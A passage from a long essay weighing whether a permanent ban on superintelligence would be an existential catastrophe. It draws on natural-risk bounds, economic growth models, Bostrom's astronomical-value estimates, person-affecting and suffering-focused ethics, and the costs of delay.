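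The median survival time, which humanity has an even chance of outlasting, is again 0.693 divided by the yearly risk. Because the risks are upper limits, these times are lower limits.

| Record of survival | Confidence in the limit | Yearly risk below | Risk per century below | Median survival of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | Near certainty | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 | 9,700 years |
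| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | Modest | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 60,000 years |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | Modest | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 600,000 years |

The last row is the least secure, since the genus has included several species and only one of them had to survive.

Only survivors can do this calculation, which might make the past look safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the effect is small. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, a species lucky enough to develop science would usually have done so within about 1,000 years, so its scientists would look back on a short history. In their simplest model, correcting for survivorship bias loosens the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction could be much larger if science always took around 200,000 years to arrive. They doubt this, because some Africans were making art and advanced tools more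 than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

A ban with a 1 in 14,000 risk of ending each year would have about even odds of lasting 10,000 years. The yearly risk from natural disasters is probably much lower than that, and people could reduce it further without superintelligence. In 2022, for example, NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

### How long the Earth lasts

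The sun will be about 10% brighter in a billion years. A warmer climate makes rain dissolve rock faster, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air. If this response is strong, the planet stays cool but its plants eventually die from lack of carbon dioxide. If it is weak, the plants die from heat. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) simulated both cases and found that plants could last 1.35 to 1.84 billion years with a strong response and 1.68 to 1.87 billion with a weak one.

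Most earlier estimates were nearer 1 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) still finds at least a billion years likely, unless volcanic gas output varies a great deal. Animals may have less time than plants. *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated Atmosphere* (2021) estimates that the air will stay rich in oxygen for less than 1.5 billion years. In *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly*, Farnsworth, Lo and Valdes (2023) expect a mass extinction of mammals in 250 million years, when the continents join and the climate becomes too hot, though people with air conditioning might do better than other mammals.

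So even if nothing else ended the plateau, it would end when the biosphere did, unless people shaded the planet, moved it or left it. Ord thinks shading is almost achievable with today's technology, though he recalled that the shade would need to block only about 1% of sunlight per billion years. On Haqq-Misra and Wolf's figures, it would have to block about 9% after the first billion years. That would take a screen larger than Canada, but people would have plenty of time to build it.

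Reaching other stars would be hard, since a ship travelling at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe would take about 75,000 years to get to the nearest one. Ord expects that a civilization able to last millions of years could make the journey, and that lasting that long is the harder part. Nobody knows whether people could make the journey without advanced AI. Inspectors couldn't reach the settlers, and even a radio message would take more than four years to arrive, so each colony would have to choose to keep the ban.

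None of this affects a ban that lasts 10,000 years, which is one hundred-thousandth of a billion.

### Dangers people have already made

A ban on AI would leave nuclear weapons and engineered diseases in place. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude both from their limits because our ancestors never faced them. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused human extinction, then by his estimate the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural risk in the table.

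Human extinction is hard to cause. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. Ord guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war.

Ord worries more about engineered disease. In his book he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI. A ban would remove the largest of these risks. But if the pandemic risk stayed at 1 in 30 every century, humanity would have an even chance of surviving about 2,000 years and a 3% chance of reaching 10,000. These estimates rest on one philosopher's guesses. Ord hopes the present danger will pass, but people living under a ban would still need some way to bring that about.

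### When stopping raises the risk

Some economists argue that technological growth is itself the way to reduce existential risk. An early draft of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* warned that even a short stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects. He developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) assume that the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe per year, depends on the level of technology. If X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X). While technology advances, the world passes through each level once, and faster progress means less time at the dangerous levels. If technology stops, the hazard rate stays constant, X grows without limit, and a catastrophe is certain eventually.

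Speed helps only if later levels are safer. In the model, they can be, because as people get richer, one more car or holiday adds less to their lives while they have more to lose by dying, so they will give up more for safety. The hazard can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Lasting survival is possible in the model only if each doubling of income adds less to people's lives than the one before.

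In their worked example, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then slowly falls. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe, and jumping ten years ahead would add about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping today would instead fix the yearly risk at 0.1%. On these numbers, stopping would be safer for roughly the first three centuries, because it avoids the peak. But after 1,000 years, the world that stopped would have a 37% chance of having survived, against about 65% for the one that went on, and the stopped world's chance would keep falling towards zero. By their formula, growth could slow to a little over 0.5% a year after 1,000 years, and keep slowing, without making a catastrophe certain, but a catastrophe would eventually be certain if growth stopped, as it does on a plateau.

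Whether stopping is safe depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from inventing new things, as with the balls in Bostrom's urn, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that complete stagnation is the safest path. But in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they add that stopping is perfectly safe only if no risky technology exists yet, and nuclear weapons already exist. We therefore have to compare the dangers people already face with the ones they would meet next. On Ord's guesses, a single 1 in 10 risk from AI equals about three centuries of the risks from pandemics and nuclear war combined. Someone who accepts those figures should think a ban makes humanity safer for about 300 years, and for longer if superintelligence would not have ended the other risks.

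*Existential Risk and Growth* is also about speeding up or slowing down all technology together. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, treated it as a case against technological pauses in general. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that holding back methods for engineering pathogens while supporting vaccines may do more good than changing the overall pace. A ban on superintelligence alone would let other technology advance, so it would not be stagnation in their sense. It would come closer to stagnation if governments had to close chip factories and stop much of computer science to enforce it.

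A similar economic model can even favour giving up AI. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI speeds up economic growth, and the risk of extinction rises with consumption. If extra consumption quickly loses value for a planner, that planner would almost never choose to develop the AI. The same rapid loss of value leads rich societies to buy safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

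The most damaging criticism is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who sets safety policy for the whole world as well as its preferences allow. Carl Shulman objected to the same assumption in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, commenting on a review of it called *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*. He pointed out that such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals. Governments build them because they fear being conquered, and they still fear it however rich their citizens become. Another commenter replied that rivalry was only part of the problem, and that people's neglect of future generations probably mattered more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

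If Shulman is right, neither growth nor stopping would make the world safe by itself. Cooperation between rival states would help, and a world that had kept a ban on AI for centuries would have shown a great deal of it. Its governments might also have agreed to scrap most of their nuclear weapons, or to inspect one another's biology laboratories. Neither step requires new technology, so the hazard could fall even on a plateau, a possibility that the simplest version of the model excludes by assumption. However, cooperation on one danger doesn't guarantee cooperation on others. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, and then built thousands more warheads.

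### Muddling along

Other people expect a world without AGI to go badly for different reasons. Sam Altman has said that the only alternative to making AGI go well is to wait for an asteroid. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated at least a 50% chance that, without AI, we will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years.

Altman's asteroid might not come for a long time, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that one at least 5 kilometres across hits the Earth about every 6 million years. Alexander's forecast is harder to dismiss. Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied abandoned technologies for the research group AI Impacts, agrees that the problems behind it are real, including weak defences against disease, slow growth and threats to democracy. But he thinks the chance that they lead to death or dystopia is far below 50%, and that avoiding them would not justify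 the roughly 20% risk of extinction that Alexander sees in AI. He expects a world without AGI to keep making progress, though slowly and with difficulty.

Heninger's main example is American nuclear power. No American nuclear plant begun after 1978 opened until 2023, because regulators kept tightening the rules until new plants cost too much to build. Growth probably suffered a little, but the American economy still roughly tripled in size over those 45 years. Someone who learned in 1978 that this gap was coming might have wrongly predicted a war, an economic collapse or a police state.

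The example is a little weaker than it sounds. Companies finished dozens of reactors they had already begun, and nuclear power still supplies about a fifth of the country's electricity. Coal and gas supplied the power that the unbuilt reactors would have, and few people noticed the harm. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide, so the unbuilt reactors would have saved lives too. A society that gave up superintelligence might likewise never notice the cures it had missed.

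Forty-five years is also too short to reveal a slow decline. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a pause in all of science and assumes that it has no effect at first, because discoveries take years to reach the public. The generation that imposed a ban would therefore lose less than its grandchildren would.

There might also be fewer of those grandchildren. In Aschenbrenner's earlier model, growth eventually stops unless the population keeps rising, since people do the research. The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If women then had 1.5 children each on average, about 350 million people would be left after ten generations. AI systems could make up for the missing researchers, but a ban might forbid the most capable systems. Birth rates could also recover, and nobody can forecast them 300 years ahead.

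### Medicine and science with limited AI

How well people lived would depend heavily on how much AI the ban allowed. Some useful programs do only one job and pose no danger of taking over. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations to train, which is below the 10^22 at which MIRI's draft treaty starts to require approval. In a large Swedish trial, another such program helped radiologists find more breast cancers while cutting the work of reading scans by 44%.

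Under terms like those in the MIRI draft, scientists would also keep today's general models, some of which can solve open problems in physics. They might lose these models under a strict reading of the Sanders–Casar bill.

With only limited AI, much of medicine would still advance slowly. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and the trials take years. Today's tools mainly help chemists find more candidates to test, while a superintelligence might predict most of the failures.

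Useful AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company reported that they had set their software to seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. A ban on superintelligence would not cover such a program, so people would need other safeguards against its misuse.

Most of these benefits would disappear if governments had to enforce the ban by closing chip factories. Training AlphaFold 2 on ASCI Red, a supercomputer from 1997, would take about 95 years.

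## Would a permanent ban be an existential catastrophe?

People on a plateau might live comfortably for a billion years, but by Bostrom's definition they would still have suffered an existential catastrophe. Whether that would be bad is a separate question, which depends mostly on whether a future with vastly more people would be vastly better. Philosophers disagree about that.

### What the definition covers

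*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) lists four kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity could die out early. It could survive but never reach technological maturity, which Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. It could reach maturity in a way that wastes most of its potential, or reach it well and then ruin its prospects. Permanent stagnation includes a plateau in technological progress, so a ban that ended this progress for good would count as a catastrophe however happy people were under it.

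Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, and could even be good if it prevented a worse one. Someone who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone can therefore agree with him that a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe and still want it, because a plateau is better than extinction.

His general definition counts only the loss of "desirable" development, but his list includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. He presumes that such a failure would be a great loss unless somebody shows otherwise, because people with mature technology could plausibly create enormous numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

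The word "catastrophe" suggests a sudden disaster, but one question in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* is whether an existential catastrophe has to look catastrophic. People would probably celebrate the signing of a permanent ban, even if the ban were an existential catastrophe.

### Could a society decline superintelligence and lose nothing?

Since technological maturity requires only that capabilities be quickly available, a civilization could be mature and still choose not to use some of them.

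A society might have engineers who know how to build a safe superintelligence and could finish one within five years, but citizens who vote against it once every generation. This society is arguably close to maturity, since a superintelligence could rapidly invent most of what the society lacks. So far its refusals have only caused delay, and Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of humanity's potential.

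Another society might burn the textbooks, close the chip factories and sign a treaty that nobody may amend. Its people would live much as the voters do, but they couldn't build a superintelligence even if they wanted to. Bostrom's definition clearly covers this case. That is awkward for supporters of a permanent ban, because the measures that make a ban last often also take the choice away.

The society that keeps voting no might still lose something if it refused forever. Bostrom has a category for civilizations that develop mature technology but never use it well. However, it covers only irreversible failures, and these citizens could vote yes next time. Much depends on how one defines the loss. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to judge by how history turns out or by the prospects at a given moment, and whether to measure lost potential or lost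 expected value.

Suppose each generation living under a ban has a 1% chance of voting to lift it. The chance that 1,000 generations in a row refuse is about 1 in 23,000, so the society has lost little expected value. If a taboo has made voting to lift the ban unthinkable, the society's engineers can still build advanced AI, but they never will. The society has kept its potential in one sense, but it has lost almost all the expected value that depended on using that potential.

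### A dystopia that people want

Ord calls a bad future that people can't escape an unrecoverable dystopia. In *The Precipice*, he says civilization would survive in such a future but be stuck in "a terrible form, with little or no value". According to the EA Forum's page on dystopias, he sorts these worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one.

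A permanent ban could fit any of these descriptions. It would be enforced if a ruling minority maintained it with cameras and police. An undesired ban is harder to picture, but the EA Forum page borrows an example from Scott Alexander. Everyone in his imaginary society must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. They all hate the system, but it survives because each person fears the rest. A ban could last for the same reason if every government came to want superintelligence but expected the others to bomb its data centres if it tried to build it.

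In a desired dystopia, most people would support the ban, and they would be terribly mistaken. In the page's own example, which a ban might prevent, people gradually hand everything over to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, until nobody is left to enjoy a rich and busy world.

Whether a happy plateau counts as a dystopia depends on whether "little value" means little in itself or little compared with what was possible. Considered in itself, a happy plateau hardly sounds like a "terrible form" of civilization. But classical utilitarians rank outcomes by total happiness. For them, even a world where everyone lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might be a dystopia if it lasted for ever, because most of the happiness that people could have had would be missing.

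Critics find the comparative reading absurd. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, would judge a peaceful paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years to be a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war. A longtermist who simply adds up happiness would reach an even stranger conclusion, that a nuclear war from which civilization recovered would be a much smaller loss than settling for that paradise.

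### How much would be missing?

Bostrom starts with the Earth, where a billion people living at a time for a billion years would make 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Using today's population and longer estimates of how long the biosphere will last would multiply this by about ten, which makes no difference to what follows.

He then considers the part of the universe that people could reach, which on his assumptions contains roughly 10^19 stars. If one star in a thousand had a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years, those 10^16 planets would support 10^34 years of biological life.

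Digital minds would raise the total much further. Bostrom assumes that a star can power 10^42 computer operations a second and that a human mind needs 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 minds. Over an average stellar lifetime of 5 billion years, all the stars would give about 10^54 years of experience. He offers both totals as lower bounds.

A civilization that stayed on Earth would therefore have one part in 10^16 of the biological total, or one part in 10^36 of the digital one. For comparison, one part in 10^16 of the Earth's history so far is about 14 seconds.

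These ratios measure how much would be lost by staying on Earth, which may not be how much would be lost by giving up superintelligence. Reaching 10^34 requires starships and habitable planets, and people might manage both without superhuman machines. If they did, a ban on superintelligence alone would lose far less. But reaching 10^54 requires digital minds, which a ban meant to last would probably have to forbid too.

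Even with his smallest estimate, 10^16 future lives, Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives (10^16 × 10^-8). This counts in favour of a ban if the alternative is extinction. Bostrom takes the billion-year figure from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the difference between a war that killed 99% of people and one that killed everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. The long history that Parfit wanted to protect would take place on Earth, and a plateau would preserve nearly all of it.

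In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls writing in 2016 that the thought of politicians taking Bostrom's calculation literally made him extremely uneasy.

### Ban or build?

Suppose humanity must either ban superintelligence forever or build it now, and that building it leads either to a good future or to extinction. Let extinction be worth 0 and the future under a ban be worth 1. If a good future is worth V and the chance of getting it is p, building has an expected value of pV, which is higher than the value of the ban when p is greater than 1/V.

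Suppose the future under a permanent ban is worth 1 and a failed attempt to build advanced AI is worth 0. If success is worth 10, building is the better choice when the chance of success is above 10%. If success is worth 10^16, the chance only has to be above one in 10^16. To favour the ban, people would have to be sure that the chance was lower than that, and nobody can be that sure of anything about AI.

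The ratio 1/V is also the plateau's value as a fraction of a good future's value. Someone who thinks superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction should want a permanent ban only if a plateau would be worth more than 90% as much as a good future. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, more than 5% would be enough.

| How value grows with years of life | Good future | Chance of success that building needs |
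|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 10^54 years | More than 1 in 10^36 |
| In direct proportion | 10^34 years | More than 1 in 10^16 |
| By the same amount for each tenfold increase | 10^54 years | More than 33% |
| By the same amount for each tenfold increase | 10^34 years | More than 53% |
| Levels off, with the plateau already at 90% of the maximum | Either | More than 90% |

In the two middle cases the plateau scores 18, because it contains 10^18 years of life, and the larger futures score 34 and 54.

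If value grows in proportion to the number of lives, no realistic estimate of the danger of AI could justify a permanent ban. If value instead levels off as the number of lives grows, the choice depends heavily on how dangerous AI is.

The argument for direct proportion is that a happy life is worth as much to the person living it whether it is the billionth or the trillionth, so it is hard to see why the later life should add less to the world. But anyone who accepts this should also give up a guaranteed billion years of comfortable life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the universe, because the gamble's expected value is 10,000 times as high (10^-12 × 10^16). Most people would call that reckless, and Bostrom himself says that very small chances of vast value pose an unresolved problem. A ceiling on value avoids the gamble, but it also implies that once a civilization is close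 to the ceiling, saving a billion happy people on one more planet hardly matters.

If someone is unsure which view is right, gives the proportional view a 1% chance of being true, and averages across the views, V is still around 10^14, almost entirely because of the proportional view. Other ways of handling moral uncertainty don't let one view dominate like this, and Bostrom regards the right method as an open question.

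Bostrom also suggests a rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Someone who applied it mechanically would treat the plateau as no better than extinction, since both are existential catastrophes, and would trade a certain billion years of human life for a 1% chance of a good future. Bostrom says the rule has exceptions, and this case looks like a good candidate unless one already accepts the proportional view.

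The calculation also assumes that the ban never ends. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people will eventually lift it and reach a good future. With V at 10^16, the ban then has an expected value of about 10^14, and building now needs more than a 1% chance of success to have a higher one. So the size of V is a much stronger argument against making a ban impossible to lift than against having one.

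### The people alive now

Most of those numbers come from counting people who don't exist yet. The simplest form of person-affecting ethics counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026) adopts it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. This perspective also weighs heavily against a permanent ban.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so when x is below 97%. In terms of the earlier choice, a good future is worth 35 plateaus, which is still large but far less than 10^16.

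The answer depends on what superintelligence could do and how people value extra years. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent to that bet, so most people must value later years less.

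One standard way to represent this is to raise the length of a life to the power 1 − γ, where a higher γ means that later years count for less. At γ = 0.26, which Bostrom takes from health economics, the highest acceptable risk in the simple choice falls from 97% to about 93%. At γ = 0.9, it falls to 30%.

The risk of death a person should accept from superintelligence also depends on how long they have left to live. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, while a person with 60 years left should accept only up to 25%. The old and the ill would therefore sacrifice the most under a permanent ban.

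One might reply that a normal lifespan is enough, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view because it treats a person as a cup that about 70 years of life can fill. He agrees that this view would justify a much longer wait for superintelligence, but he thinks people find it attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even today, many old people want more time. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

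Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which surgeons ask for before they operate. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence, though he admits that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban. He also expects that ordinary people would think it mad to ask what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000. That is a guess, but it fits what Bostrom says about the coin flip.

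Another problem with the model is that it treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. This follows from Bostrom's footnote saying that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Most people would call killing 97% of people mass murder, and the gamble is arguably worse because it would probably end humanity as well.

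In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other important factors would affect the best timing. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for conclusions that people in power may act on. Still, the paper shows that ignoring the unborn doesn't justify a permanent ban. Each new generation would be alive in its turn and would have much the same reason as ours to want the ban lifted.

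### Suffering

Suffering-focused ethics prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness. On this view, leaving the galaxy empty loses nothing and avoids the risk that 10^34 years of life would contain far more misery than all of history so far.

H.F., the forum writer who asked why humanity couldn't do without AGI, leaned towards this view. A reader asked H.F. to choose between an empty universe and a perfect utopia that included one second of a very mild headache. H.F. chose the empty universe, fearing that serious suffering might arise later in the utopia. When the reader specified that the utopia would stay perfect for ever, H.F. found it much more attractive but still thought the empty universe might be the more rational choice. Most people would find that hard to accept, but one can worry about suffering without going that far.

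Suppose building advanced AI also has a chance h of leading to a future as bad as the good one is good. If the stakes in both futures are enormous compared with the value of the future under a ban, building is better than a ban only when p, the chance of the good future, is greater than h. If suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness, p must be more than a hundred times h. Even a 1% chance of the terrible future would then rule out building, because p would have to exceed 100%.

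The plateau would also contain a great deal of suffering. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after a life on a factory farm. At that rate, they would kill 8 × 10^19 over a billion years. People could end factory farming without superintelligence. Helping wild animals that die of hunger and parasites would be much harder, but Bostrom suggests that mature technology might make it possible. A suffering-focused case for a ban therefore needs evidence that advanced AI would probably add more suffering than it relieved.

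### Keeping what people already value

Other objections appeal to what people care about now. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that we have reason to keep valuable things that exist even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Few people would want to demolish a medieval cathedral to make room for a finer one. A supporter of a ban could similarly argue that human life is good and is ours, and that we needn't trade it for something better.

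The conservative argument fails if existing value merely counts for more per unit. If it counted a hundred times as much, the figure of 10^16 would fall to 10^14 and the result would be the same. Conservatives have to deny that value is something to add up and maximize at all, as Cohen did.

It is harder for them to say exactly what they want to conserve. Cohen was mainly concerned with particular valuable things, and the most valuable particular things we have are people. A plateau would preserve the pattern of human life, but every person would still die.

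Samuel Scheffler would not see that as a simple loss. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine that they would live to old age but the Earth would be destroyed 30 days after their death. He thought that many activities, such as cancer research, would then seem much less worth doing, because we rely on other people to carry on after us. He also argued that our values make sense only within lives that end. People on a plateau would have both successors and ordinary lifespans, and nothing in his example suggests that they would need 10^34 years of successors.

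H.F. put the idea more bluntly, saying that to be human is to be biological, mortal and Earthbound. Bostrom disagrees. He doubts that our biological species is what we have reason to value, and he thinks that permanently preventing people from changing their nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project, or a network of overlapping ones. It includes the search for a more just and peaceful society, for knowledge and for great art, and the hope that our grandchildren will care about their own grandchildren. Adams thought we owe this project some loyalty, and that continuity with the past matters as well as the quality of life at any one time.

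Bostrom takes this as a reason to avoid every kind of existential catastrophe, since each would end the project or greatly limit it. This clearly holds for extinction, but less clearly for a plateau, where people could still pursue justice and write novels for a billion years. But Adams described the search for knowledge as potentially endless, and a ban would close off part of it. It would also be odd to measure the project's value by the number of planets settled. If 10^16 planets would not make it 10^16 times as valuable, a plateau might keep a large share of its value, and a fairly modest risk of extinction from AI could then justify a ban.

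Some critics reject the assumption that technology leads towards a better life. Philippe Verdoux, in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009), challenged the idea that the history of technology is a history of progress, partly because inventions have given humanity new ways to destroy itself. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, traces the idea that unrealized potential is a catastrophe to beliefs including transhumanism and total utilitarianism, which most people don't hold.

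An idea's origins don't show that it is false, and a poor record so far wouldn't prove that mature technology would be bad. Verdoux's point also doesn't clearly support stopping here. If past inventions made life more dangerous, a plateau at today's level would leave dangerous ones, such as nuclear weapons, in place. Still, these critics are right that calling the plateau a catastrophe depends on a contestable view of what is good.

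Bostrom says that many moral outlooks support preventing existential catastrophes. His examples include satisfying people's preferences, democratic deliberation, the duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and the religious thought that God would not want us to smash his masterpiece. These all provide strong reasons to prevent extinction but much weaker reasons to avoid a plateau, so the broad agreement he describes mostly disappears when everyone survives. A majority might prefer a plateau after careful thought, and the people living on it would still be passing humanity on to their children.

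### Can one generation choose for the rest?

If huge majorities in every country approved the ban by referendum, that would meet Häggström's demand for consent, but only for the people who voted. Adults may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for themselves, yet courts in many countries will order one for a child whose parents refuse it. If a billion people lived on Earth at a time for a billion years, the founding generation would be about one in ten million of the people who lived under the ban.

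One reply, based on Parfit's work, is that a ban would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the founders harmed them by adopting the ban. This is a fair defence of adopting the ban, but a weaker defence of keeping it in force. Someone dying in 3000 of a disease that a safe superintelligence could cure would already exist, and would be better off if people lifted the ban in time.

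Building superintelligence could also bind later generations, because it could cause extinction, which nobody can undo. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose something that only looked best at the time. Since our values may be confused, he wants to preserve our ability to recognize what is valuable and steer towards it. This argument counts equally against rushing to build superintelligence and against adopting a ban that nobody may amend.

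He doesn't think standing still would keep our options open. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which would be safe on the launch pad or in space but will crash if it hovers until the fuel runs out. The comparison assumes that a technological plateau can't be made safe. Supporters of a ban would say it can, for instance by scrapping nuclear weapons and controlling dangerous biology.

Even repeated refusals to build superintelligence might not amount to a free choice never to build it. Bostrom points out that, at any given time, the people with power over such decisions may be neither very old nor very sick. Each cohort might then prefer to wait a few more decades, and this could continue for a thousand years without anyone deciding that superintelligence should never exist.

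Later generations could accept the loss for themselves only if they understood what they were giving up and could still decide otherwise. A ban that destroyed knowledge of advanced AI or forbade amendment would prevent this.

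## Can a ban last long without becoming permanent?

A ban that later generations could lift would leave the choice to them, and by one measure very little would be lost even if they waited 10,000 years. The danger is that they would never lift it, since a ban that its founders meant to end can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### What a delay costs

As space expands, some galaxies move beyond humanity's reach every year. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of humanity's potential. At that rate, waiting 10,000 years would lose two parts in a million, and waiting a million years would lose 0.02%. If value grows in proportion to the number of lives, a ban that kept people on Earth permanently would lose all but one part in 10^16.

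In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) similarly thinks a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay means that more than ten trillion people never live. But galaxies last for billions of years, and ten million years is only 1% of a billion, so even a delay that long would lose only a small share of the people who could ever live.

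Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, doubts the assumptions behind this argument. It holds only if a second galaxy is worth as much as the first, replacing everyone alive today with other people would be no loss, and a happy life in ten million years counts as much as one now. Waiting must also not make the eventual civilization any worse, which is hard to believe over very long periods. People who fear that a machine might end up with slightly wrong values should also worry about how human values could change over 10,000 years. If the eventual civilization were even 1% worse, that would far outweigh the lost galaxies.

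### What else happens during the wait

People living under a ban would still face nuclear war and engineered diseases. An existential risk of only one in a million per year adds up to about 1% over 10,000 years, an expected loss 5,000 times the value of the lost galaxies.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk from other dangers while people wait. If the background risk is s a year and the risk of launching in year t is p(t), the chance of a good outcome is e^(−st) × (1 − p(t)). People should keep waiting as long as another year of safety research raises that chance more than the year's other dangers lower it.

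Suppose launching advanced AI today carries a 20% risk, research halves that risk every ten years, and the background risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. The best wait before launching is then about 38 years. If the background risk were 1 in 100,000 a year, the best wait would still be only about 104 years. Waiting thousands of years makes sense only if safety research is extremely slow. For example, if the launch risk halved every 1,000 years and the background risk were 1 in 100,000 a year, the best wait would be about 3,800 years.

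The order in which technologies arrive matters too. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said he would like superintelligence to come before a revolution in biotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could deal with the dangers of later inventions. Suppose synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI each carry a 10% risk of extinction. Humanity would have a 90% chance of survival if AI came first and removed the other two risks, but only an 81% chance if people banned AI until it was perfectly safe and faced the other two risks in the meantime. If the risk from AI were 30%, though, the ban would be safer.

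People also die of ordinary causes while they wait. Bostrom puts the toll at 170,000 a day, which would come to about 620 billion over 10,000 years. In the same 2026 paper, he works out how long people alive today should wait if they want to live as long as possible on average. His formula for the best wait is (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], where p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. The formula gives these waits:

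| Risk of launching today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

When research is very slow, launching early is better because waiting achieves so little, unless the risk is so high that people should never launch. All the waits in the table are shorter than the 40 years the average person has left to live. A 200-year ban is therefore hardly better than a permanent one for the people who sign it. The difference benefits people born late enough to see the ban end.

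### The long reflection

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed that humanity use a long wait to work out what it wants. In Ord's strategy, which *What is existential security* quotes, humanity first reaches "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It then deliberates, in a period called the long reflection, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its potential.

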